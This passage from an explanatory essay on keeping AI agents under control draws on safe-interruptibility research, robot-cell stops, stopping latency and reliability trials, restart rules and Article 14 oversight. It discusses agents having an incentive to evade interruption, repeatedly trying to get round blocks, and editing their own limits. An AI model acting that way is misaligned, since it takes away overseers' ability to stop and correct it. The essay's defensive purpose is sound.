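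Orseau and Armstrong propose a way to remove the incentive during training. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as part of its task, and the agent learns as if nobody would interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common learning method, already works this way because it values each action by the best action that could follow, whatever the agent did next. Sarsa, another method, learns from the action that did follow, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a small change fixes this.

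Applying the proof to a safety limit is difficult. Early in training, some interruptions must be skipped so that the agent can explore what lies beyond them. A speed limit that lapsed at random would be unsafe near people, so this stage would have to take place in simulation. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Companies commonly use such methods to train language models.

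A developer who can't be sure that training has removed an agent's incentive to evade control has to make both the limits and the stopping mechanism hard to evade. The agent should have no access to the program that enforces its limits or to the one that stops it.

### Combining limits and stops

Robot cells already use both kinds of control, and the same arrangement would suit AI agents.

| Control | When it acts | What happens to the agent | Counterpart in a robot cell |
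|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous limit | During normal work | The system refuses or delays an action, and the agent carries on | Speed or force limit |
| Automatic stop | When the agent breaks a limit or the monitoring fails | The agent halts and loses its access | Protective stop |
| Manual stop | When a person sees a danger that the other controls have missed | The agent halts and loses its access | Emergency stop |

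Reaching a limit and breaking one need different responses. If an agent limited to 50 deletions requests another and the server blocks it, the limit has worked and the agent can do something else. If the log shows 60 deletions, the limit has failed, and the agent should stop until someone finds out why. Repeated attempts to get round a block should also trigger the automatic stop, since the next attempt might succeed. Developers would have to set the threshold for repeated attempts carefully, because agents often retry failed commands for innocent reasons.

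The stop has to end everything the agent has started, because halting the language model doesn't cancel running commands, scheduled jobs or other agents. Unlike Yue's messages from her phone, a dependable stop would work even if the model didn't respond to it, by revoking the agent's access tokens and ending its processes.

Developers would also have to define a safe state for each kind of work, because stopping an AI agent, like cutting the power to a humanoid robot, doesn't necessarily make it safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some in both and some in neither. The system could undo the unfinished transfer or complete the current record before it halts. An agent that runs a hospital's appointments may need to hand over to a person, because patients will keep calling.

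Robot makers measure how long an arm takes to stop, and AI developers could do the same for agents. If 1,200 agents each act every five seconds and take 10 seconds to stop, they complete 2,400 more actions after someone presses a stop button. Limits on what the agents can do should ensure that people can undo or tolerate those actions. The test should use as many agents as the company runs, because a thousand agents may take longer to stop than one.

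To be 95% confident that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. These would be tedious to run on a robot arm, but trials on software can run overnight. The developer would have to repeat the trials after any change that might affect the stop.

Restarting needs rules too. Just as closing the gate of a robot cell doesn't restart the robot, an agent shouldn't resume just because an alarm has cleared. A person should check the cause first, and the agent must not be able to reset the stop or edit its own limits. A checksum of the settings, like the one in the 2025 robot standard, would show whether anybody had changed them.

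The model's developer can't do all of this alone, because it doesn't know which of a customer's files matter or who is on duty at weekends. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into a system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. In a factory, the integrator does this work. A small business that connects an agent to its email has no integrator, so the developer would have to supply cautious default caps and a stop button that works from a phone.
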